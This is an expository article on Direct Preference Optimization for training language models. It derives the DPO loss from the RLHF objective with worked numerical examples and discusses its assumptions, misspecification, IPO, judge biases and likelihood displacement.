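# Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as the baseline for training language models on preferences

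## Background: training a language model on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. DPO replaces both steps with one supervised loss on the judgements, and researchers now use it as the baseline for new preference-training methods. DPO and RLHF are designed to optimize the same mathematical objective, so most of the background needed to understand DPO comes from RLHF.

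### The probability of a response

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

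A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly with length, and a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. In practice, people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.11, or about −1.71. No term in the sum can be positive, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones regardless of quality, which matters for any loss that compares responses of different lengths.

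The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for picking actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before any training on preferences. Developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to raise their log-probability, token by token, so that it learns to imitate them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, described the limits of imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The SFT loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it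 raises the probability of every example in the data, including poor ones.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a chosen response and a rejected one, where a labeler judged the chosen response better. People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

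The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, even the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. This made it plausible to use a strong language model as the labeler. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, against 66% between humans. A single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent to simulate a group of human annotators, so they built 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A thousand such labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the human price. Model labels are now the norm. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that most modern DPO training uses them, and Song (2026) describes the same shift across the field in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

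To learn from noisy comparisons, one needs a model of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a single number attached, its reward r, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

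The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real judgements, pooled from dozens of people with different tastes, may not follow this pattern. But the assumption is convenient because it turns preference learning into ordinary classification.

### RLHF and its objective

RLHF as OpenAI practised it has three stages:

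1. Train an SFT model on example responses.
2. Sample responses from it, collect preferences between them, and fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number.
3. Use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards responses with high reward.

The reward model is typically the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score r. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Labelers agreed with one another at roughly the same rate.

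In the third stage the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses sampled from the policy. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses, a policy that keeps the even split has a divergence of 0, one with a 90/10 split has 0.37, and one that always gives the same response has 0.69. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. Song opens his account of the field with this objective, six years after Stiennon and colleagues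 wrote down the same trade-off.

Responses consist of discrete tokens, so one cannot differentiate the expected reward directly through the sampling step. The usual solution is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts β times the log-ratio from the score. PPO then adjusts the token probabilities while limiting how much each update can change them. In InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

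The penalty on drift exists partly because the reward model is an approximation. It learned from responses that the SFT model tends to produce, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike those responses. Without the penalty, the policy will learn to produce bad text that the reward model scores highly.

The KL penalty's other purpose is to keep responses varied. Without it, the objective is just expected reward, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues described the penalty as an "entropy bonus" that deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". Rafailov and colleagues, whose DPO inherits this objective, also say the penalty is meant to maintain the diversity of generations and prevent mode collapse.

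### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is the average of minus the log-probability of an outcome:

H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

If a model can give four responses to a prompt and each has probability 0.25, its entropy is log 4, or 1.39 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). If one response has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of responses, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

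The phrase "entropy bonus" is only partly right for the KL penalty. The penalty term, −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), equals β times the entropy of the policy plus β times the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's responses. The entropy part favours varied responses, but the other part favours responses that are already likely under the reference model, which can mean concentrating on a few common answers. How much variety the policy keeps therefore depends on β, on the rewards and on how varied the reference model was to begin with.

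"Entropy" has two uses for language models. Sequence-level entropy is the quantity above, taken over whole responses. Token-level entropy is the spread of the next-token distribution at one position, which researchers usually average over positions. Sequence-level entropy equals the expected sum of the token-level entropies along a response sampled from the model. But sequence-level entropy and average token-level entropy can move in opposite directions when response length changes. A model that writes 100 tokens at an average entropy of 0.5 per token has a sequence-level entropy of 50. If training makes it write 200 tokens at 0.3 each, its sequence-level entropy rises to 60 even though its average token-level entropy falls by 40%.

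Neither number depends on what the responses mean. A model that always answers "yes" but makes ten independent fifty-fifty choices of wording has an entropy of 6.9, while one that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, in fixed words, has an entropy of 0.69.

### Win rates and the models that judge them

Researchers mostly measure the success of preference training by win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed baseline's. The judges were originally people. In the summarisation work, for instance, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

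Because human judging is slow and expensive, a strong language model now usually does it instead. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also found that the order of the answers could change the verdict. When they showed two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 was consistent in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. A common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only when both verdicts match. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time.

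Response length also affects the judgments of GPT-4-class models. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline responses, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself while varying one line of its prompt. The model won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. That 41-point difference is larger than most of the differences between training methods that people have used such benchmarks to establish.

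Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the response, how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length, transformed so that extra length counts for less and less. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same experiment gave 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

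Length control does not correct for formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five more recent judge models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always picks markdown, scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time, though on a subsample of just 30 pairs. Order effects had almost disappeared. The paper's results on length are inconsistent. In the detailed figures, some judges favour longer answers and Claude Sonnet 4 mildly favours shorter ones, but the list of main claims describes a preference for conciseness in every model.

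These biases are a bigger problem in preference training, because similar models often label the training pairs and then judge the trained model's outputs. A method can raise its win rate by training the policy to use layouts that the judge scores higher.

### Why a simpler method mattered in 2023

OpenAI had shown that RLHF worked, but few groups outside the large companies could reproduce it. In July 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues listed the obstacles in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. PPO needs four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. It is unstable and sensitive to its settings, each failed run is expensive, and there was little open code to start from. Two months earlier, the AlpacaFarm team had named the cost of human data and the lack of reference implementations as barriers. The trouble lay more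 in getting PPO to run well than in what it could achieve, since AlpacaFarm's own implementation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%.

According to Lambert, when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, most openly released models that claimed to be "aligned" had only been through SFT. DPO needed no reward model, no value model and no sampling during training, but people didn't find data and settings that made it work well until that autumn, with the open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, attributes part of the team's progress to the stability of DPO training and leaves a comparison with PPO at scale to future work.

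## How the DPO loss is derived

PPO works towards the best policy for the RLHF objective by trial and error, one batch of sampled responses at a time. The objective also has an exact solution, but it can't be used directly for a real language model because computing it requires a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the sum cancels if one rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits that expression to preference pairs.

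A small example can illustrate the whole derivation. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5.

### Step 1: solve the objective

Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over responses sampled from the policy, so they combine into one:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

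Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms then merge into one logarithm:

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Its sum is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

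which people call the partition function. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

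In the example, the factor is 1 for A and C and e², or 7.39, for B. The products are 0.5, 2.22 and 0.2, which sum to Z = 2.92, so the optimal probabilities are about 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. A and C have equal rewards, so they keep their old ratio of 5 to 2. This policy has an expected reward of 0.76 and a drift penalty of 0.22, for a total of 0.54. The reference model scores 0.30 on the same objective, and a policy that always answers B scores 0.40, because its higher reward doesn't make up for the larger penalty. With β = 1, the optimal probability of B would be 0.54. With β = 0.1, it would be above 0.999.

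Z(x) is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Summing over all of them is infeasible, so the formula gives no practical way to produce π*.

### Step 2: write the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the probability is lower.

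For A, B and C, the log ratios are −1.07, 0.93 and −1.07. Multiplying them by β gives implicit rewards of −0.535, 0.465 and −0.535. The second term, β log Z, is 0.535, and adding it to each implicit reward recovers the true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The difference between B and A is 1 with or without this term.

### Step 3: substitute into the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Both responses carry the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

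P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

This cancellation makes DPO possible because it removes the sum over all responses. The formula now needs only the probabilities that two models give to two responses. In the example, this gives σ(1), so people prefer B to A 73% of the time, as the true rewards imply. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

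### Step 4: fit the policy to the preferences

The optimal policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place and looks for the parameters θ that make the observed preferences most likely. That means minimising the average negative log-likelihood:

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π_θ(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ) ]

It is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be. The expression inside σ is the margin. In code the loss takes four lines, much as Lambert writes it in his lecture:

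```
policy_diff = policy_logp_chosen - policy_logp_rejected
ref_diff = ref_logp_chosen - ref_logp_rejected
margin = beta * (policy_diff - ref_diff)
loss = -logsigmoid(margin)
```

Each input is the log-probability of a whole response. Training starts with the policy as a copy of the reference model, so for a pair in which B is chosen over A, policy_diff and ref_diff are both log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51. The margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. At the optimum, policy_diff is log(0.76/0.17), or 1.49, while ref_diff is still −0.51. Multiplying their difference of 2 by β gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313.

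A margin of 2 would reduce the loss on that pair further, to 0.127, but disagreement in the data keeps the policy from going that far. If people's choices follow the true rewards, A wins 27% of its comparisons with B, and the loss on those pairs rises as the margin grows. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the loss is 0.693 at the start, 0.582 at a margin of 1 and 0.665 at a margin of 2. It is lowest when the margin equals the true difference in reward. Real datasets often contain each pair only once, in which case there are no opposing comparisons to limit the margin.

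The derivation still works if the reference model is replaced with an arbitrary prior distribution, which need not be the SFT model or even a language model. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) show this in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* and obtain several published variants of DPO by choosing different priors. For instance, a prior that shrinks exponentially with response length gives a variant that discourages long responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) similarly classifies later methods by the component of the loss they change.

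### In what sense the language model is a reward model

The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The precise claim concerns groups of equivalent reward functions. The paper calls two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C to the same prompt are equivalent to rewards of 5, 6 and 5, because each response's reward differs by 5.

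Equivalent rewards produce the same Bradley-Terry preferences, so preference data can't be used to distinguish them. They also produce the same optimal policy, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator of π* and Z by the same factor. Any of them can therefore be used to find that policy.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, every such class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) for some distribution π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives another reward in the class, because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By step 2, this new reward is also the implicit reward of the optimal policy. The paper then shows that each class has only one such reward. If two distributions gave equivalent implicit rewards, one would be the other multiplied by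 a factor that depends only on the prompt, and since both sum to 1, that factor must be 1. In the example, the class of 0, 1 and 0 contains only one implicit reward for this reference model and this β, which is −0.535, 0.465 and −0.535.

DPO loses no generality by considering only implicit rewards, because an implicit reward can explain any preferences that some reward function could explain. Its optimal policy is the language model itself, so no further step is needed to find it. After training, the model can also be used as an ordinary reward model. A response's score is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, with the difference multiplied by β. These scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because they leave out the term that cancelled, which varies from prompt to prompt.

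The word "secretly" can mislead, however, because any language model defines an implicit reward relative to any other model that gives every response nonzero probability. This reward is zero for every response before training, and preference training makes it informative.

A response can also have a higher implicit reward than another and still be less probable. Suppose the reference model had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With the same rewards and β, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. The implicit reward of B is still 1 higher than that of A, but the policy produces A more than twice as often. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives each chosen response more probability than the rejected one. This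 condition fails whenever the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, as it does here when A is rejected in favour of B.

The derivation does not need this condition, because each step holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases. With enough comparisons of all three responses, DPO's minimum here is at the same probabilities of 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04. Their argument is better read as a criticism of the objective that both methods share, which can leave the reference model's bias towards a rejected response in place. Their proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, changes that objective by adding constraints that push the optimum towards the chosen response.

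### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO arrives at the optimal policy for the RLHF objective, π*, only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover all the relevant responses, and the language model can represent π*.

RLHF assumes Bradley-Terry just as DPO does, because the usual reward model is trained with the same loss. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce their choices. When Bradley-Terry fails, as it does here, both methods still lead to the same policy as long as the other two conditions hold, but that policy is based on a wrong model of people's preferences.

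When data is missing, a policy can minimise the DPO loss without maximising the RLHF objective. The DPO loss involves only responses that appear in pairs. Suppose the dataset for the running example compares A with B many times and never includes C. Minimising the loss then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 4.43 but does not constrain C's probability. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.41 and 0.50 has the same loss as the true optimum. On the RLHF objective it scores 0.19, worse than the untrained reference model's 0.30. Adding comparisons between B and C would fix the problem, because the difference between A and C then follows from the other two differences. Even without those comparisons, RLHF has some protection because it samples from the policy during training and directly penalises drift towards C.

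The last condition is that the model can represent the optimal distribution. Step 1 minimizes over all possible distributions, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class". In such a class, one can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately, as long as the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. A transformer has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, and changing a parameter to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Theorem 1 guarantees that some distribution corresponds to every class of rewards, but a given network may have no setting of its weights that produces that distribution.

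### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when this last condition fails. An estimator is misspecified if the true value is not among its candidates. For DPO, the candidates are the implicit rewards the network can express.

For any pair of responses, the expected loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference rate equals the true rate, and the excess above that minimum is a KL divergence between the two rates. DPO minimises the sum of these excesses, each weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, it can bring every excess to zero, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, how often each pair appears determines which preferences the trained policy gets right.

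Their counterexample has three responses, here called K, L and M, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model is the policy at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Any change that makes K more likely makes L less likely. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Reproducing people's preference for K over M requires βθ to be 1, but reproducing their preference for L over K requires it to be −0.5, so no value of θ reproduces both.

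If nearly all the comparisons are between K and M, DPO settles close to βθ = 1. The resulting policy puts K first and makes L, the best response, less likely than before training. With β = 1, the numbers are:

| Policy | K | L | M | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs K against M | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
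| Optimum of the RLHF objective for this policy class | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

In the second row, training on preferences has lowered the expected reward. The example assumes unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so noise cannot explain the drop. It also assumes that DPO finds the exact minimum, which rules out poor optimisation. Every response has a probability of one third under the reference model, so none of them is rare under it.

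Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which would raise the expected reward in any policy class, but only if its reward model is accurate. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the methods without assuming an accurate reward model, though they do assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each final policy on the RLHF objective with the true reward. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both fall short, either method can do better. The second case is plausible, since InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

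Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which uses the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between rewards. Close to the reference model, a reward affects the RLHF optimum only if it pushes the policy's parameters in some direction. In the K, L and M example, changing the parameter makes one of K and L more likely and the other less likely, so adding the same amount to both rewards exerts no net push. AuxDPO adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response inside the loss, and penalizes any combination of these numbers that would push the parameters. With 1.5 added to both K and L, the implicit rewards can match the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly at βθ = −0.5, whatever the mix of pairs. For large β, the resulting policy is the RLHF optimum. For β = 1, the policy moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should, and its expected reward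 is 1.20.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Two earlier modifications of DPO, IPO and DPOP, reached 31.7% and 32.6%. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO (46.6%) and AuxDPO (52.0%) was smaller. They also measured how often three models gave the better answer a higher score than the worse one. AuxDPO led in nearly every setting, though IPO beat it on MMLU-Pro for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback.

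These gains are sizeable but weak evidence that misspecification held DPO back. The comparison leaves out two-stage RLHF, the method whose solution AuxDPO is meant to recover. The theory behind AuxDPO also applies only when β is large and the policy barely changes, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default.

The counterexample also has only one parameter for three responses, while a language model has billions of parameters and, as Gopalan and colleagues note, far fewer training pairs. Such a model can usually fit all its training pairs at once, so the conflict between K and L need not arise within the training data. It would have to show up on other prompts and responses, where it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to generalise. Having so many parameters also weakens the case for AuxDPO. If each training response pushes the parameters in an independent direction,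 AuxDPO's extra numbers produce no net push only when they are all zero. They then have an effect only because the penalty is soft, and some of AuxDPO's advantage may come from that softness, which lets the loss fall with less change to the policy.

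## What DPO training does to the probabilities of responses

The derivation shows where the DPO loss has its minimum when there are enough comparisons. In practice, training starts from the reference model, takes many small steps on a finite set of pairs, and usually stops before reaching any minimum. The trained model therefore depends on how each step changes the probabilities of responses, including the vast majority that appear in no pair.

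### The gradient

For one pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of m:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π_θ(chosen | x) − ∇log π_θ(rejected | x) ]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−m) weights each pair by how wrongly the model ranks it. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when every margin is 0. It is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3 and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

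DPO's gradient gives the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses coefficients of equal size, but it can push the two responses by different amounts. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so it is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. If SFT has already made the chosen response likely, DPO raises it weakly, but it pushes an unlikely rejected response down at almost full strength. Only the weight σ(−m) reduces that push as training goes on. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, argues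 that this weight is often too weak to suppress the push from rejected responses that already have low probability under the model.

### The loss depends only on the margin

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −100. Training lowers the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −140. Their implicit rewards are now −1 and −4, so the margin is 3. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.049, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely. A policy that put the two responses at −90 and −120 would have the same loss.

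Lambert shows a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin between the chosen and rejected responses widens while the chosen response's log-probability gradually falls.

There is also an argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to a later paper by Rafailov and others, that the chosen responses have to become less likely. Over responses sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. So when the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, for instance because it was fine-tuned on them during SFT, their average log-probability can't rise. The argument is weaker when developers sample both responses from the reference model and then label them, because the bound then applies to the average over chosen and rejected responses together. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can then rise if that of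 the rejected ones falls further.

### Why the drift penalty can stop working

With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is optimal.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the consequence for the KL penalty. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. The true reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is large but finite. If the dataset contains only one judgement of the pair, the observed preference rate is 100% or 0%. The best-fitting reward difference is then infinite, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. This is true for every positive β, so the coefficient meant to control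 drift has no effect on the optimum.

A reward model in RLHF learns from the same labels with the same loss, so it should have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because reward models underfit in practice and developers regularise them. Their scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it would lack this protection.

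Real DPO runs don't reach infinite margins. The weight σ(−m) is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so margins grow much more slowly as they get larger. Pairs also share parameters, and opposing labels on similar pairs limit how large the margins on those pairs can get. The argument still shows that β alone may not determine how far the policy drifts. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data also matter, because they affect how far the margins have grown when training stops.

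The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimization (IPO). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that people prefer the policy's response, and log-odds grow without limit as the preference rate approaches 100%. IPO maximises the preference rate itself, which can't exceed 1. On labelled pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

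L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

Here h is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, before multiplication by β. With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. The policy at −110 and −140 has an h of 30 and an IPO loss of 625, compared with 25 for the untrained model. IPO is also much less sensitive to having a single label. In the 80% example, the best h under IPO is 3 with many judgements and 5 with a single judgement for the more popular response. Under DPO, it is 13.9 with many judgements and infinite with that single judgement.

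IPO still constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. A policy that gives the chosen response a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −115 has an IPO loss of zero, even though both responses have become far less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

Probabilities sum to 1, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's log-probability during successful training. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

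Their simplest experiment uses prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens. After one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall during each run, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
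|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; Yes |

In the last row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or multi-token responses. None of these can explain a result with one prompt and one-token responses. Razin and colleagues saw similar results when they skipped the SFT stage and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

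Their explanation starts from how a model computes its logits. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. To raise the chosen token's logit relative to the rejected token's, training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

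A made-up example with one-dimensional vectors shows how this goes wrong. Let "Yes" have the value 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2, with starting probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. "No" is the preferred response and its value is 1 higher than that of "Never", so training increases the hidden value. If it increases by 1, the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by 1, −1 and −2, and the probabilities become 0.575, 0.415 and 0.010. The DPO loss has fallen because "No" went from 16 to 43 times as likely as "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer. The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves the way "No" is closer to "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which this example leaves out.

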